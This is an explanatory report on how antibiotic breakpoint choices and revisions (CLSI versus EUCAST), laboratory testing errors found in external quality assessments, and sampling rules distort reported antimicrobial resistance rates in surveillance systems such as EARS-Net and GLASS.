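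EUCAST relied on the same rule in 2026, when it proposed lowering the R breakpoint of ceftazidime-avibactam, a drug combination for highly resistant infections, from 8 to 4 mg/L for *E. coli* and its relatives. Pfizer objected that some treatable infections would then count as resistant, especially those from bacteria with KPC, an enzyme that destroys many antibiotics. EUCAST replied that few isolates have an MIC of 8 mg/L, even among those with KPC, and that the resistance rate could not rise by more than their share. That is true of the average rate, but the rate would rise much more in a hospital with an outbreak of a strain with that MIC.

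### The same isolates under two standards

Mahosot Hospital in Vientiane belongs to the Southeast Asian network that considered switching from CLSI to EUCAST. In *Impact of CLSI and EUCAST breakpoint discrepancies on reporting of antimicrobial susceptibility*, Cusack, Ashley and colleagues (2019) calculated how the switch would change the hospital's figures. They applied both organisations' 2018 breakpoints to the zone diameters its laboratory measured in 2017, counting one isolate of each species per patient, which gave 428 isolates of *E. coli*, 208 of *K. pneumoniae* and 78 of *P. aeruginosa*.

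The table shows the results for ciprofloxacin and for amoxicillin-clavulanic acid, a widely used penicillin combination. Agreement is the share of isolates that got the same letter from both standards.

| Species and drug | Resistant by CLSI | Resistant by EUCAST | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli*, ciprofloxacin | 46.5% | 59.1% | 77.8% |
| *K. pneumoniae*, ciprofloxacin | 13.9% | 37.5% | 61.5% |
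| *P. aeruginosa*, ciprofloxacin | 10.3% | 28.2% | 82.1% |
| *E. coli*, amoxicillin-clavulanic acid | 19.9% | 52.3% | 64.7% |
| *K. pneumoniae*, amoxicillin-clavulanic acid | 22.1% | 35.6% | 85.6% |

Switching to EUCAST breakpoints would have nearly tripled the ciprofloxacin resistance rate in *K. pneumoniae*. The resistance rate for amoxicillin-clavulanic acid rose mostly because EUCAST has no intermediate category for this drug. 24.5% of *E. coli* isolates changed from intermediate to resistant, and another 7.9% changed from susceptible to resistant.

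Most other combinations hardly changed. Gentamicin resistance in *E. coli*, for example, went from 41.6% to 42.1%.

The laboratory is one of the few in Laos that can supply resistance data, so an artificial rise there would have distorted the national figures too. GLASS recommends both standards and treats ciprofloxacin resistance in *E. coli* and *K. pneumoniae* as a priority. Cusack and colleagues found it unclear how GLASS would handle the discrepancies.

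All the zones in the study were produced by CLSI's disk method, but EUCAST sets its zone breakpoints for its own method. The team left out ceftazidime because the two standards use disks with different amounts of that drug, but smaller differences in method may remain. CLSI's 2019 revision brought its ciprofloxacin breakpoints closer to EUCAST's, so the gap would be smaller with newer editions.

Cusack and colleagues also found 20 papers whose main aim was to compare the two standards. Nineteen reported significant discrepancies for at least one combination of species and drug, nearly always with more resistance or less susceptibility under EUCAST. A paper that tests many combinations can easily find one discrepancy, and researchers may be more inclined to publish a comparison that finds a difference. The consistent direction of the discrepancies is stronger evidence than the number of papers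 reporting them. The notable exception came from India, where more urinary *E. coli* were classified as susceptible to meropenem and imipenem, a closely related drug, under EUCAST.

A later Indian study shows how much of the gap remained after 2019. In *Interpretation of Antimicrobial Susceptibility Testing Using European Committee on Antimicrobial Susceptibility Testing*, Gaur, Hada and colleagues (2023) used the 2022 editions to interpret the inhibition zones of 356 isolates of *E. coli* and related bacteria, though not every isolate had a result for every drug.

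| Drug | Resistant by CLSI 2022 | Resistant by EUCAST 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Ciprofloxacin | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| Amoxicillin-clavulanic acid | 48.6% | 78.9% |
| Amikacin | 27.1% | 59.1% |
| Fosfomycin | 7.1% | 54.2% |
| Meropenem | 19.4% | 14.6% |

The ciprofloxacin gap had closed. The gap for fosfomycin, a drug for bladder infections, was very large because CLSI accepted a zone of 16 mm as susceptible and EUCAST required 24 mm. CLSI tightened its amikacin breakpoints in 2023, so that gap should be smaller now. Meropenem resistance was again lower under EUCAST, so EUCAST is not always stricter, even for one of the most important hospital drugs.

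### Zurich before and after its switch

The university laboratory in Zurich has a good record of an actual change in breakpoints, because it stored zone diameters and could reinterpret them. *Effects of clinical breakpoint changes in CLSI guidelines 2010/2011 and EUCAST guidelines* (Hombach, Bloemberg and Böttger, 2012) applied the 2009, 2010 and 2011 CLSI guidelines and the 2011 EUCAST guidelines to 3,713 isolates from January 2010 to May 2011.

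The effect of changing a single drug's breakpoints varied widely between species. Switching from CLSI 2009 to EUCAST 2011 breakpoints raised the reported rate of ciprofloxacin resistance from 27.5% to 28.3% in *E. coli*, from 12.0% to 17.5% in *K. pneumoniae* and from 15.9% to 29.7% in *P. aeruginosa*.

*P. aeruginosa* has its own breakpoints, but *E. coli* shares its breakpoints with *K. pneumoniae* and *Enterobacter cloacae*, a gut bacterium that causes hospital infections. Hombach and colleagues attributed the different results to the natural spread of zone diameters. EUCAST then classed isolates with ciprofloxacin zones below 19 mm as resistant. Wild-type *E. coli* has zones of 25 to 42 mm, well above that breakpoint. Wild-type *E. cloacae* has zones of 20 to 38 mm, so even a small loss of susceptibility can take an isolate across it. The resistance rate for *E. cloacae* rose from 2.6%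 to 6.0%.

Among the same 306 *E. cloacae* isolates, the rate of resistance to ertapenem, a relative of meropenem, was 2.6% by CLSI's 2009 breakpoints, 7.2% by its revised ones and 10.1% by EUCAST's. A reader who saw those figures in three successive annual reports would probably conclude that resistance was spreading fast.

Zurich has low to moderate resistance. Hombach and colleagues expected a change of breakpoint to have a larger effect around the Mediterranean, where inhibition zones tend to be smaller, and a smaller effect in Scandinavia. If they are right, changing the breakpoint also alters the apparent differences between countries, even when they all adopt it on the same day.

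The laboratory switched to EUCAST on 1 July 2011. In *Change of Antibiotic Susceptibility Testing Guidelines from CLSI to EUCAST*, Wolfensberger, Sax and colleagues (2013) compared the hospital's antibiograms for the year before (2,540 isolates) and the year after (2,688 isolates). An antibiogram is a table of the share of isolates susceptible to each drug, which doctors use to choose a treatment before a patient's own results arrive. The researchers also reread the second year's zones using the old CLSI breakpoints, to separate real changes in resistance from those caused by the new breakpoints.

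| Species and drug | Susceptible, year before (CLSI 2009) | Susceptible, year after (EUCAST 2011) | Year after, reread by CLSI 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli*, cefepime | 97.1% | 93.1% | 95.8% |
| *P. aeruginosa*, meropenem | 79.7% | 78.3% | 88.1% |
| *E. coli*, amoxicillin-clavulanic acid | 81.3% | 87.9% | 85.3% |
| *E. coli*, ceftriaxone | 87.8% | 92.5% | 92.7% |

Susceptibility to cefepime, an injected antibiotic, seemed to fall by 4 percentage points, but the new breakpoint accounted for 2.7 of these and the other 1.3 could be chance. Published susceptibility to meropenem hardly changed because the stricter breakpoint cancelled out a real improvement of more than 8 points. The change for amoxicillin-clavulanic acid was partly real and partly artificial, and the change for ceftriaxone was real.

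For most combinations in the hospital, the choice of breakpoint made no difference. The distance between two breakpoints did not reliably predict the size of the effect. For *E. coli* and meropenem, EUCAST's S breakpoint was 6 mm stricter than CLSI's, but every isolate was susceptible by both because none had a zone in between. For *E. coli* and amoxicillin-clavulanic acid, the breakpoints were only 1 mm apart, but susceptibility differed by 2.6 percentage points because many isolates had the zone size that counted as susceptible under only one of them.

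Such shifts can affect treatment, because guidelines often advise against using a drug before test results are in if too few local isolates are susceptible. For bladder infections, a common minimum is 80% susceptible. Wolfensberger and colleagues warned that the apparent drop in *P. aeruginosa* susceptibility to meropenem, from 88.1% to 78.3%, could push doctors towards more toxic or less effective drugs for patients with life-threatening infections.

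### Counting R or counting S

Some reports give the share of R isolates, others the share of S, and others combine I and R as "non-susceptible". A change of breakpoint can alter one of these figures and leave another unchanged.

In the Zurich isolates of *P. aeruginosa*, cefepime resistance was 12.2% under CLSI and 19.8% under EUCAST, while susceptibility was 80.2% under both. The two standards had the same S breakpoint, but EUCAST had no I category, so every isolate that was I under CLSI became R. In Laos, by contrast, meropenem resistance in *P. aeruginosa* stayed at 5.1%, but nine of the 78 isolates moved from S to I.

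*Analysis and Presentation of Cumulative Antimicrobial Susceptibility Test Data* (Kohlmann and Gatermann, 2016) describes an extreme case from a laboratory in Bochum, Germany. In 2014 the German breakpoint committee lowered the susceptible (S) breakpoint for ampicillin and *E. coli* from 8 to 0.5 mg/L, to tell doctors that ordinary strains might need a higher dose. After the laboratory adopted the change in March, its reported susceptibility to ampicillin fell to 0%, while its resistance rate stayed about the same.

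The same thing will happen on a larger scale if EUCAST adopts its proposed meropenem breakpoints for *Pseudomonas*, on which it held a second consultation until 31 October 2026. Reported meropenem susceptibility would drop to zero in every country that uses EUCAST. Reported resistance would change much less, because only isolates with an MIC of 8 mg/L would be reclassified as resistant.

Counting only R as resistant is therefore safer under EUCAST's current policy, but it would not have helped in Zurich. Reporting S, I and R separately lets readers see which isolates changed category.

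Other choices also affect a resistance rate, sometimes more than the breakpoint does. In one hospital that the Bochum laboratory serves, including swabs from routine admission screening raised the share of *S. aureus* isolates resistant to methicillin by 20 to 22 percentage points. Including repeat isolates from the same patients raised some *P. aeruginosa* resistance rates by up to 10 points.

### Breakpoints change while hospitals catch up

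The committees revise their tables every year, and the changes add up over a decade. *Breakpoint drift* (Sallam, 2025) compared CLSI's zone diameters from 2015 and 2025 for ten combinations of bacteria and drugs, and found that the R breakpoint had become stricter in nine. For *E. coli* and its relatives with ciprofloxacin, a zone of 21 mm was just wide enough to count as S in 2015 but counts as R in 2025. Sallam chose the ten combinations to make a point, so they do not show how common such changes are.

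EUCAST made a similar change in January 2026. Slides by its chair in *EUCAST Today* (Gatermann, 2026) give new breakpoints for co-trimoxazole, a common drug for urinary infections. For most relatives of *E. coli*, the breakpoints changed from S ≤ 2 and R > 4 mg/L to S ≤ 0.5 and R > 0.5 mg/L. An isolate with an MIC of 1 or 2 mg/L was classed as susceptible in December 2025 and resistant a month later. European co-trimoxazole resistance rates for 2026 may therefore jump, by an amount that depends on how many isolates have MICs of 1, 2 or 4 mg/L.

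A jump in the reported resistance rate is fairly easy to spot when it happens on a known date. When laboratories adopt a revised breakpoint at different times, the effect is harder to spot because it spreads over several years and looks like a gradual trend.

*Uptake of Revised CLSI Breakpoints and Potential Impact among Hospitals* (Nkwata, England and colleagues, 2024) covers 741 US hospitals in 2022, all of which report test results to the National Healthcare Safety Network of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). CLSI had revised six sets of breakpoints between 2010 and 2019, and between 75% and 93% of the hospitals had adopted each one. Hospitals that had adopted the revised breakpoints reported more resistance than those that had not. The difference was largest for *P. aeruginosa* and the carbapenems, the family of drugs that includes meropenem, with 14.91% of isolates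 non-susceptible in hospitals that had adopted the revised breakpoints and 10.11% in the others.

This difference is too large to be chance, but the comparison does not show that the breakpoints caused it. In Zurich and Laos, researchers read the same isolates twice, whereas the American figures come from different hospitals with different patients. Large teaching hospitals may update their breakpoints sooner and also treat sicker people, who carry more resistant bacteria. Nkwata and colleagues report no adjustment for such differences. The hospitals also reported their own breakpoints in a survey, and some may have answered wrongly.

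Even if outdated breakpoints explained the whole gap of nearly 5 points, the national rate would not be far off. If a quarter of isolates came from hospitals with old breakpoints, in line with the lowest uptake in the survey, the combined rate would be 13.7%, about 1.2 points too low. Comparisons between individual hospitals could be off by much more, because the entire gap could be artificial.

The problem can also arise within one laboratory. *Species distribution and antimicrobial susceptibility profiles of nontuberculous mycobacteria* describes a centre in Shandong, China, that tested relatives of the tuberculosis bacterium at the same drug concentrations throughout but revised its criteria several times to follow CLSI. In 18 of 41 combinations of species and drug, the centre classified the same MIC differently at different times. Resistance differed between periods in 6 of 11 comparisons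 for drugs without a CLSI breakpoint and in 2 of 21 for drugs with one.

### Is the rise in resistance partly an artefact?

Sallam argues that some of the reported rise in resistance may come from changes in breakpoints rather than in bacteria. He compares this to hypertension diagnoses, which rise whenever doctors lower the blood pressure that counts as hypertension. His article is an opinion piece that relies mainly on the Zurich study by Hombach and colleagues. That study shows that reclassification can raise a resistance rate, but it cannot show how much of the rise in any country was caused by reclassification.

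A better test is to look at years when the breakpoints stayed the same. Evans, Winkler and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of MIC Breakpoint Changes for Enterobacterales on Trends of Antibiotic Susceptibilities*, examined 21,214 *E. coli* and 8,686 *K. pneumoniae* isolates from a hospital in Atlanta between 1988 and 2022. Susceptibility to cefepime, ceftazidime and levofloxacin was already declining by 0.2 to 2.4% a year before CLSI revised the breakpoints, so reclassification cannot explain that decline.

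When CLSI revised its ceftazidime breakpoints in 2010, susceptibility fell by a further 5.7 points in *E. coli* and 5.2 in *K. pneumoniae*, more than two years' worth of decline even at the fastest of those rates. But levofloxacin susceptibility rose by 8.4 and 11.4 points after 2013, the year in which Evans and colleagues place the revision. A stricter breakpoint can only lower susceptibility, so something else must have changed, perhaps the patients or the test system. Such changes could also explain part of the ceftazidime drop.

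Genetic data provide a check that depends less on breakpoints. The ECDC reports a rising share of isolates with *bla*NDM, a gene for an enzyme that destroys carbapenems. Strains that already had the gene have spread, and other successful strains have acquired it. Changing a breakpoint does not affect whether an isolate carries the gene, although laboratories may still use an MIC to decide which isolates to test for it.

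Sallam's claim is right for certain drugs in certain years, when the artificial change can be larger than the real one, but the evidence does not support it as a general explanation for rising resistance. In Zurich, the reported rates for most combinations did not change, and for meropenem the new breakpoint masked an improvement.

Infections with reclassified isolates can be harder to treat. *Impact of Reappraisal* cites studies in which patients had longer hospital stays or treatment failures when their bacteria had raised MICs for ciprofloxacin and related drugs but still counted as susceptible. For such reasons, a US committee proposed lowering the ciprofloxacin breakpoint in 2015, four years before CLSI lowered it. The 40% in the example at the start is probably a better estimate of how often ciprofloxacin will fail than the 25%, but it would be a mistake to plot both figures on one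 chart and report the difference as a trend.

### Labels, raw values and rereading

The simplest remedy is to report which breakpoints a laboratory used. Sallam proposes adding the standard and year to each category, as in "R, EUCAST 2021" instead of just "R". He also proposes marking the dates of breakpoint revisions on resistance charts, just as many charts of COVID-19 cases marked changes in the case definition. With these labels, readers can see that two figures may not be comparable, but they can't tell how large the distortion is.

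A laboratory can measure the distortion by interpreting one period's results with both the old and the new breakpoints, as Wolfensberger and colleagues did and advise others to do. This takes little extra work if the laboratory has kept its MICs or zone diameters. With those values, it can also apply today's breakpoints to results from ten years ago and get a consistent series.

MICs are more useful than zones for this purpose because the two standards use different disks for some drugs. At the time of the Zurich studies, CLSI's cefotaxime disks contained six times as much drug as EUCAST's, so Hombach and colleagues could not apply one standard's breakpoints to zones measured with the other's disks and had to leave cefotaxime out.

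Many surveillance records lack the raw values. Ali, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of minimum inhibitory concentration data*, checked 393,359 *E. coli* isolates that 974 American hospitals had tested in 2022 against ciprofloxacin or levofloxacin. Only 43.7% had a reported MIC. Some of those MICs could not be classified because the laboratory had reported a range such as "1 or less", which includes both S and R isolates under the current ciprofloxacin breakpoints. Ali and colleagues could classify about 40% of all the isolates from their MICs.

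For these isolates, the laboratory's own category matched the current CLSI breakpoints 99.5% of the time. That is reassuring, but the figure leaves out the laboratories most likely to have mismatches. A test panel whose lowest ciprofloxacin concentration is 1 mg/L can be used with the old breakpoints but not the new ones, and the researchers had to exclude its results of "1 or less".

Several recent studies have reinterpreted old data where they could. *Cumulative antibiogram at a tertiary cancer center in Jordan* returned to the raw MICs for 2007 to 2022 because CLSI had revised its breakpoints during that period. *The Resistance Constellation Across the Sepsis–Uropathogen Continuum*, which covers thirteen years, applied CLSI's 2025 breakpoints wherever raw values existed and the old test method allowed it. Where only the S, I or R category remained, it kept that category, recorded which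 breakpoints had been in force and analysed those results separately.

Results recorded only as letters, without raw values, are the hardest to correct. Sallam suggests either retesting stored isolates, which is slow and possible only where a laboratory has frozen them, or estimating the correction from typical MIC distributions. The weakness of an estimate is that two places with the same resistance rate under the old breakpoint can need very different corrections, as the invented hospitals above show.

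Another option is to check that no important breakpoint changed during the study, but this is easy to get wrong. *When First‐Line Therapies Fail*, a seven-year study of infected surgical wounds, reinterpreted its raw values using CLSI's 2024 edition. Where records gave only S, I or R, it accepted those categories on the grounds that the breakpoints for ciprofloxacin, gentamicin and imipenem had not changed substantially. But CLSI made a large revision to its ciprofloxacin breakpoints in 2019, and the study period included 2020. Unless the laboratories had already adopted that revision when the study began, some of the early S results for ciprofloxacin would be R today.

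## How often do laboratories agree when they test the same strains?

Laboratories that use the same breakpoint can still put the same bacterium in different categories because their measurements differ. In an external quality assessment (EQA), an organiser measures how often this happens by sending identical strains to many laboratories and comparing their answers with the expected ones. European surveillance laboratories have taken part in one nearly every year since 2000, with a gap in 2020 during the COVID-19 pandemic.

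### Six strains in the post

The Technical University of Denmark (DTU) runs the exercise for EARS-Net. *External quality assessment (EQA) of the performance of laboratories* (Helwigh and Rebelo, 2025) describes the 2024 round, which used one strain each of *E. coli*, *K. pneumoniae*, *P. aeruginosa*, *S. aureus*, *Acinetobacter baumannii* and *Enterococcus faecium*. Three reference laboratories, in Denmark, Sweden and Australia, first tested every strain and agreed on an expected result for each drug. DTU also sequenced the strains' DNA to look for known resistance genes.

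In June DTU sent the strains to coordinators in 30 countries, who passed them on to 980 laboratories. Each laboratory received six swabs, with one strain on each, and had about two months to identify each strain's species and test it. It was supposed to use its everyday methods, as if the strains had come from patients with bloodstream infections. The laboratories then entered their MICs or zone diameters and their categories on a website. DTU scored only the categories.

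All participants were meant to use version 14.0 of EUCAST's tables, so that any differences would come from the laboratories and not from the breakpoints. But in the 2025 round, 32 of the 199 Italian participants used something other than the current edition, according to the national report, *External Quality Assessment (EQA) of laboratories* by Helwigh and Rebelo (2025).

### Easy and difficult results

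DTU scores each answer by how hard the test was and how serious any mistake was. A result counts as "difficult" if an MIC one doubling away from the expected value would fall in another category, if the expected value lies in EUCAST's area of technical uncertainty, or if EUCAST has recently changed the breakpoint. All other results are "easy".

For example, the 2024 *E. coli* strain had an expected MIC of 8 mg/L for the antibiotic amikacin, and the breakpoints were S ≤ 8 and R > 8. A measurement one doubling higher would change the result from S to R, so this result was difficult. The same strain's expected MIC for colistin was 0.25 mg/L or less, far below the breakpoint of 2, so that result was easy.

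A very major error is reporting a resistant strain as S or I, which could lead a doctor to choose a drug that will not work. A major error is reporting an S or I strain as R, which could rule out a drug that would have worked. The points reflect both difficulty and severity:

| Answer | Easy | Difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Expected category | 1 | 4 |
| S instead of I, or I instead of S | −1 | 2 |
| Major error | −3 | 0 |
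| Very major error | −4 | −1 |

A laboratory that mixes up S and I gets fewer points, but DTU still counts the result as correct in its published totals as long as the laboratory was right about whether the strain was resistant.

### Three years of results

ECDC's *External quality assessment (EQA) of the performance of laboratories* gives the figures for 2023, and its news story *‘Summary report on EARS-Net EQA 2025’ published by the European Union Reference Laboratory* (2026) gives those for 2025.

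| Year | Laboratories | Categories scored | Correct | Major errors | Very major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 871 | 53,272 | 94.7% | 3.2% | 2.2% |
| 2024 | 912 | 54,044 | 91.7% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 895 | 56,924 | 94.4% | 2.6% | 3.0% |

The rise from 91.7% in 2024 to 94.4% in 2025 is not clear evidence of progress, because DTU used different strains in the two rounds. The 2024 round included a *P. aeruginosa* strain for which only 80.9% of answers were correct, and the 2023 and 2025 rounds included no *P. aeruginosa*. Without that strain, the 2024 figure would have been 93.8%, so the strain accounts for most of the fall in 2024 and most of the recovery in 2025.

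Sending laboratories the same strain again is a better way to look for improvement. DTU used one *K. pneumoniae* strain in both 2023 and 2024, and the share of correct answers rose from 66.7% to 71.5% for amikacin, from 78.9% to 83.0% for cefepime and from 82.5% to 86.4% for imipenem. Laboratories did slightly better on the hardest tests of this strain in 2024, even though the overall score fell by three points that year.

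DTU also sent out the same *E. coli* strain three years in a row. The table shows the results for amikacin and for piperacillin-tazobactam, a penicillin combination that hospitals use for severe infections.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amikacin: expected category | R | S | S |
| Amikacin: laboratories reporting R | 64.0% | 70.8% | 66.0% |
| Amikacin: correct | 64.0% | 29.2% | 34.0% |
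| Piperacillin-tazobactam: expected category | S | R | R |
| Piperacillin-tazobactam: laboratories reporting R | 39.5% | 40.6% | 39.9% |
| Piperacillin-tazobactam: correct | 60.5% | 40.6% | 39.9% |

The laboratories gave nearly the same answers every year, but the expected answers changed. In 2022 the reference laboratories found an amikacin MIC above 8 mg/L, and in the next two years exactly 8. The piperacillin-tazobactam MIC they found went from 8 to 16 mg/L. Both changes are within the normal variation of the test. When a strain's MIC is this close to a breakpoint, even the best laboratories cannot be certain which category is right, so a low score may not mean poor work.

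### Where the errors cluster

In 2024, difficult results made up 26% of the tests and about 80% of the errors. Laboratories got roughly one in four difficult results wrong, compared with about one in 43 easy ones.

Two combinations, *P. aeruginosa* with ceftazidime and *E. coli* with piperacillin-tazobactam, accounted for 61% of all very major errors. The reference laboratories found a ceftazidime MIC above 8 mg/L for the *P. aeruginosa* strain, which is resistant, but only 6.2% of participants reported resistance. Helwigh and Rebelo say normal test variation could explain many of the errors with this strain. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation for ceftazidime, because random variation should scatter results on both sides of the expected value. Since 94% of laboratories fell on the same side, either their materials give systematically low MICs or the expected result is too high.

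The common methods had similar overall scores, from 90.7% correct for gradient tests to 93.1% for broth microdilution. Broth microdilution scored highest only because almost 30% of its tests were for colistin, which nearly everyone got right with that method. Without colistin, it would score about 90.5%, below the 91.5% for automated systems.

For particular drugs, the method mattered a great deal. The table shows the share of correct answers in 2024.

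| Species and drug (expected category) | Automated | Broth microdilution | Disk | Gradient test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli*, piperacillin-tazobactam (R) | 19.1% | 34.9% | 80.3% | 75.0% |
| *A. baumannii*, tobramycin (R) | 73.7% | 69.6% | 96.4% | 72.4% |
| *P. aeruginosa*, meropenem (I) | 86.2% | 71.8% | 22.6% | 16.1% |
| *E. coli*, cefepime (I) | 87.4% | 90.9% | 67.5% | 93.0% |
| *S. aureus*, cefoxitin (S) | 61.0% | 76.7% | 95.2% | 80.0% |

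In the first four rows, laboratories that used disks reported R more often than those that used automated systems, whether or not R was the expected answer. This matters for comparisons between countries that use different methods. Automated systems produced 80% of Italy's results in 2025, and disks produced 77% of Sweden's, according to figures in Rantakokko-Jalava, Holmgaard and Haugan (2026), *How to use Quality control to increase AST quality in your lab*. If the *E. coli* strain in the first row spread through both countries, most Italian laboratories would probably call it susceptible to piperacillin-tazobactam and most Swedish laboratories would probably call it resistant.

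The cefoxitin row is simpler to explain. Laboratories use cefoxitin to detect methicillin-resistant *S. aureus*, and EUCAST recommends disks for this test. Laboratories that used disks usually got the right result.

Errors on easy results are more worrying because normal variation cannot explain them. The *K. pneumoniae* strain had an amikacin MIC of 4 mg/L, half the highest susceptible value, but 28.5% of laboratories called it resistant. Helwigh and Rebelo suspect that differences in the growth medium were the cause. Similar problems appeared with amikacin and related drugs in other species and other years.

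In 2025 DTU sent out an *E. coli* strain with an NDM gene for carbapenem resistance. All its expected results were well away from the breakpoints, but among Italian laboratories that tested it, 13.3% missed its resistance to meropenem and 26.1% missed its resistance to meropenem-vaborbactam. Some Nordic laboratories made the same mistakes. Rantakokko-Jalava and colleagues advise laboratories to use a stricter screening value alongside the clinical breakpoint, and to check every isolate that fails it for carbapenem-destroying enzymes, even if its category is S or I.

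Some errors have little to do with testing. About 8% of answers for gentamicin and *E. faecium* were wrong in 2024, probably because laboratories had missed a reporting instruction that applied only to the exercise. 27.2% of laboratories missed the oxacillin resistance of a rare type of *S. aureus*, which EUCAST does not ask them to look for routinely. Some had probably inferred the oxacillin result from the cefoxitin result, as they normally would.

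### Gonorrhoea: better measurements, worse agreement

A smaller European exercise covers *Neisseria gonorrhoeae*, the bacterium that causes gonorrhoea. *Euro-GASP external quality assessment scheme for Neisseria gonorrhoeae antimicrobial susceptibility testing* (Jacobsson, Schröder and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2025 round, in which 27 laboratories, each from a different country, returned results. The organisers sent ten samples of six strains. They included one strain three times and two strains twice, under different codes, to check whether each laboratory got consistent results for the same strain.

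The organisers also compared the MICs. Across all drugs, 95.9% were within one doubling of the most common value for that strain, up from 93.3% in 2024. But agreement on categories fell for several drugs, including ceftriaxone, the main treatment (from 99.2% to 94.7%), and cefixime (from 100% to 94.2%). Jacobsson and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to strains with MICs close to the breakpoints.

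Ciprofloxacin had the opposite pattern. Laboratories agreed on its MICs less often than on any other drug's, at 90.7%, but all those that reported a category for a given strain reported the same one. Agreement on categories is a poor measure of how precisely laboratories work because it depends heavily on which strains the organisers choose.

The two exercises also define the right answer differently. The gonorrhoea exercise uses the category that most participants report, while DTU relies on reference laboratories. The 94% of laboratories that did not call the *P. aeruginosa* strain resistant to ceftazidime would have been correct that it was not resistant under the gonorrhoea rule. A majority rule avoids penalising everyone for an odd reference result, but it cannot detect a mistake that most laboratories share.

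### What errors do to a resistance rate

Suppose 50 of a country's 1,000 isolates are resistant to a drug. Its laboratories correctly report 97% of the resistant isolates as R (their sensitivity) and 97% of the others as not R (their specificity). On average, they report 48.5 of the 50 resistant isolates as R, but also 28.5 of the other 950. The reported resistance rate is therefore 7.7% instead of 5%, and more than a third of the isolates reported as R are not resistant.

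The general formula is:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Very major errors reduce sensitivity, and major errors reduce specificity. With both at 97%, the formula gives these results:

| True rate | Reported rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% |
| 5% | 7.7% |
| 20% | 21.8% |
| 50% | 50.0% |
| 80% | 78.2% |

When the true resistance rate is 50%, the missed and false cases cancel out. At low rates, false cases outnumber missed ones because most isolates are not resistant. This is a particular problem for new or last-resort drugs, where health agencies most want to notice a small rise. If true resistance doubled from 2% to 4%, the reported rate would rise from 4.9% to 6.8%, an increase of only 39%.

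Different error rates can also make two countries with the same level of resistance report different levels. If both have 5% resistance and use tests with 97% sensitivity, but specificity is 99% in one and 95% in the other, they will report 5.8% and 9.6% resistance.

Helwigh and Rebelo conclude that the 2024 exercise showed no systematic over- or underestimation of resistance in Europe, since both types of error were about equally common. But the expected answer was R in 48% of the tests, which is close to the proportion at which the two types cancel out. If only 5% of their patients' isolates were resistant, most of the same laboratories' errors would be false resistance. Errors that cancel out across drugs can also still bias the rate for a single drug. Helwigh and Rebelo expect laboratories to over-report *E. coli* resistance to amikacin and under-report its resistance to piperacillin-tazobactam.

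### Can surveillance figures be corrected?

If the error rates are known, the formula can be turned round to recover the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the country that reports 7.7%, this gives 0.047 ÷ 0.94, or 5%. The result is very sensitive to the specificity. If the true specificity were 95% instead of 97%, the corrected rate would be 2.9%.

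The published EQA figures of 4.1% and 4.2% cannot be used directly as error rates in this correction, because they are shares of all tests, including those in which that type of error was impossible. For example, a laboratory cannot make a very major error on a susceptible strain. Of the tests with R as the expected answer, 8.8% were very major errors, and of the rest, 7.8% were major errors, which gives a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of 92.2%. With those values, the correction turns a reported rate of 7.7% into slightly less than zero, which is impossible.

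The main reason is that DTU deliberately chooses hard strains. Only nine of the 100 invented *E. coli* isolates in the earlier table of ciprofloxacin results would count as difficult, compared with 26% of the tests in the 2024 exercise. If laboratories made errors at the 2024 rates for easy and difficult results, they would get about four of the 100 wrong, compared with eight at the overall 2024 error rate.

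Error rates also differ between drugs, and for each drug a single strain can show either how often laboratories miss resistance or how often they report it falsely, but not both. The 2024 *E. coli* strain was highly resistant to ciprofloxacin, and 99.9% of laboratories recognised this, but their results do not show how often they call a susceptible *E. coli* resistant. Six strains a year are too few for a reliable correction, which would need error rates for each species, drug and method at each MIC, as well as the MICs of the local isolates.

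Laboratories also know that they are being tested. They may repeat a doubtful result or give the swabs to their most experienced technician, so their everyday error rate may be higher than the test shows. But some errors might never reach a patient's final report, because a hospital can ask a reference laboratory to check an unusual isolate. In 2024, 49% of laboratories said they would have done so with the *K. pneumoniae* strain. The Italian results suggest that these checks catch only a minority of errors. Of the 90 Italian laboratories that made a very major error on the 2025 *E. coli* strain, only 16 would have sent it to a reference laboratory.

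Not every laboratory that supplies surveillance data takes part in the exercise. National coordinators decide which laboratories to invite, and 82 of the 977 that received strains in 2025 did not submit results. Nobody knows whether they would have done worse. EURL-PH-AMR's *Protocol for the 2026 External quality assessment (EQA) exercise* (2026), from the EU's reference laboratory for resistance, also allows laboratories that only intend to supply data to take part, so some participants may not supply any yet. Each participant counts once, however many patients' isolates it tests.

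The exercise is more useful for finding faults in individual laboratories, which receive their own results alongside the expected answers. Of the 192 laboratories that answered a survey after the 2024 round, 120 had taken corrective action, such as retesting the strains, checking their materials or updating their methods.

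## Whom do GLASS and EARS-Net sample, and how old are their figures?

A laboratory can only test the samples that doctors send it. Suppose 100 patients have the same kind of bloodstream infection, and 20 of them carry a resistant strain. A hospital that takes blood from all 100 will find 20% resistance. A second hospital takes blood only after the first antibiotic has failed, which happens to 16 of the 20 patients with a resistant strain and 8 of the other 80. It tests 24 patients and finds 67% resistance. The results can differ this much even if both laboratories make no mistakes and use the same breakpoint.

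International resistance figures combine results from hospitals that differ widely in these habits, and they come out a year or more after the patients fell ill.

### From a European hospital to the ECDC

EARS-Net reuses the categories that clinical laboratories report to doctors. The laboratories send these categories to a national surveillance network, and national representatives upload them to an ECDC database. All 27 EU countries, plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, supplied data for 2024, according to ECDC's *Antimicrobial resistance in the EU/EEA (EARS-Net)* (2025).

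EARS-Net accepts only isolates from blood and from cerebrospinal fluid, the liquid around the brain and spinal cord, and more than 99% come from blood. Both fluids are normally sterile, so a bacterium found there is probably making the patient ill. ECDC leaves out urine and wound samples because countries differ in how readily people see a doctor and in their guidelines on whom to test. This makes countries easier to compare, but the results cover seriously ill patients and are of little use for understanding the bladder infections that family doctors treat.

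ECDC keeps only the first isolate of each species per patient per year, so that one patient with ten blood tests does not count ten times. But if a patient has a susceptible *E. coli* in January and a resistant one in March, after treatment, only the January result counts.

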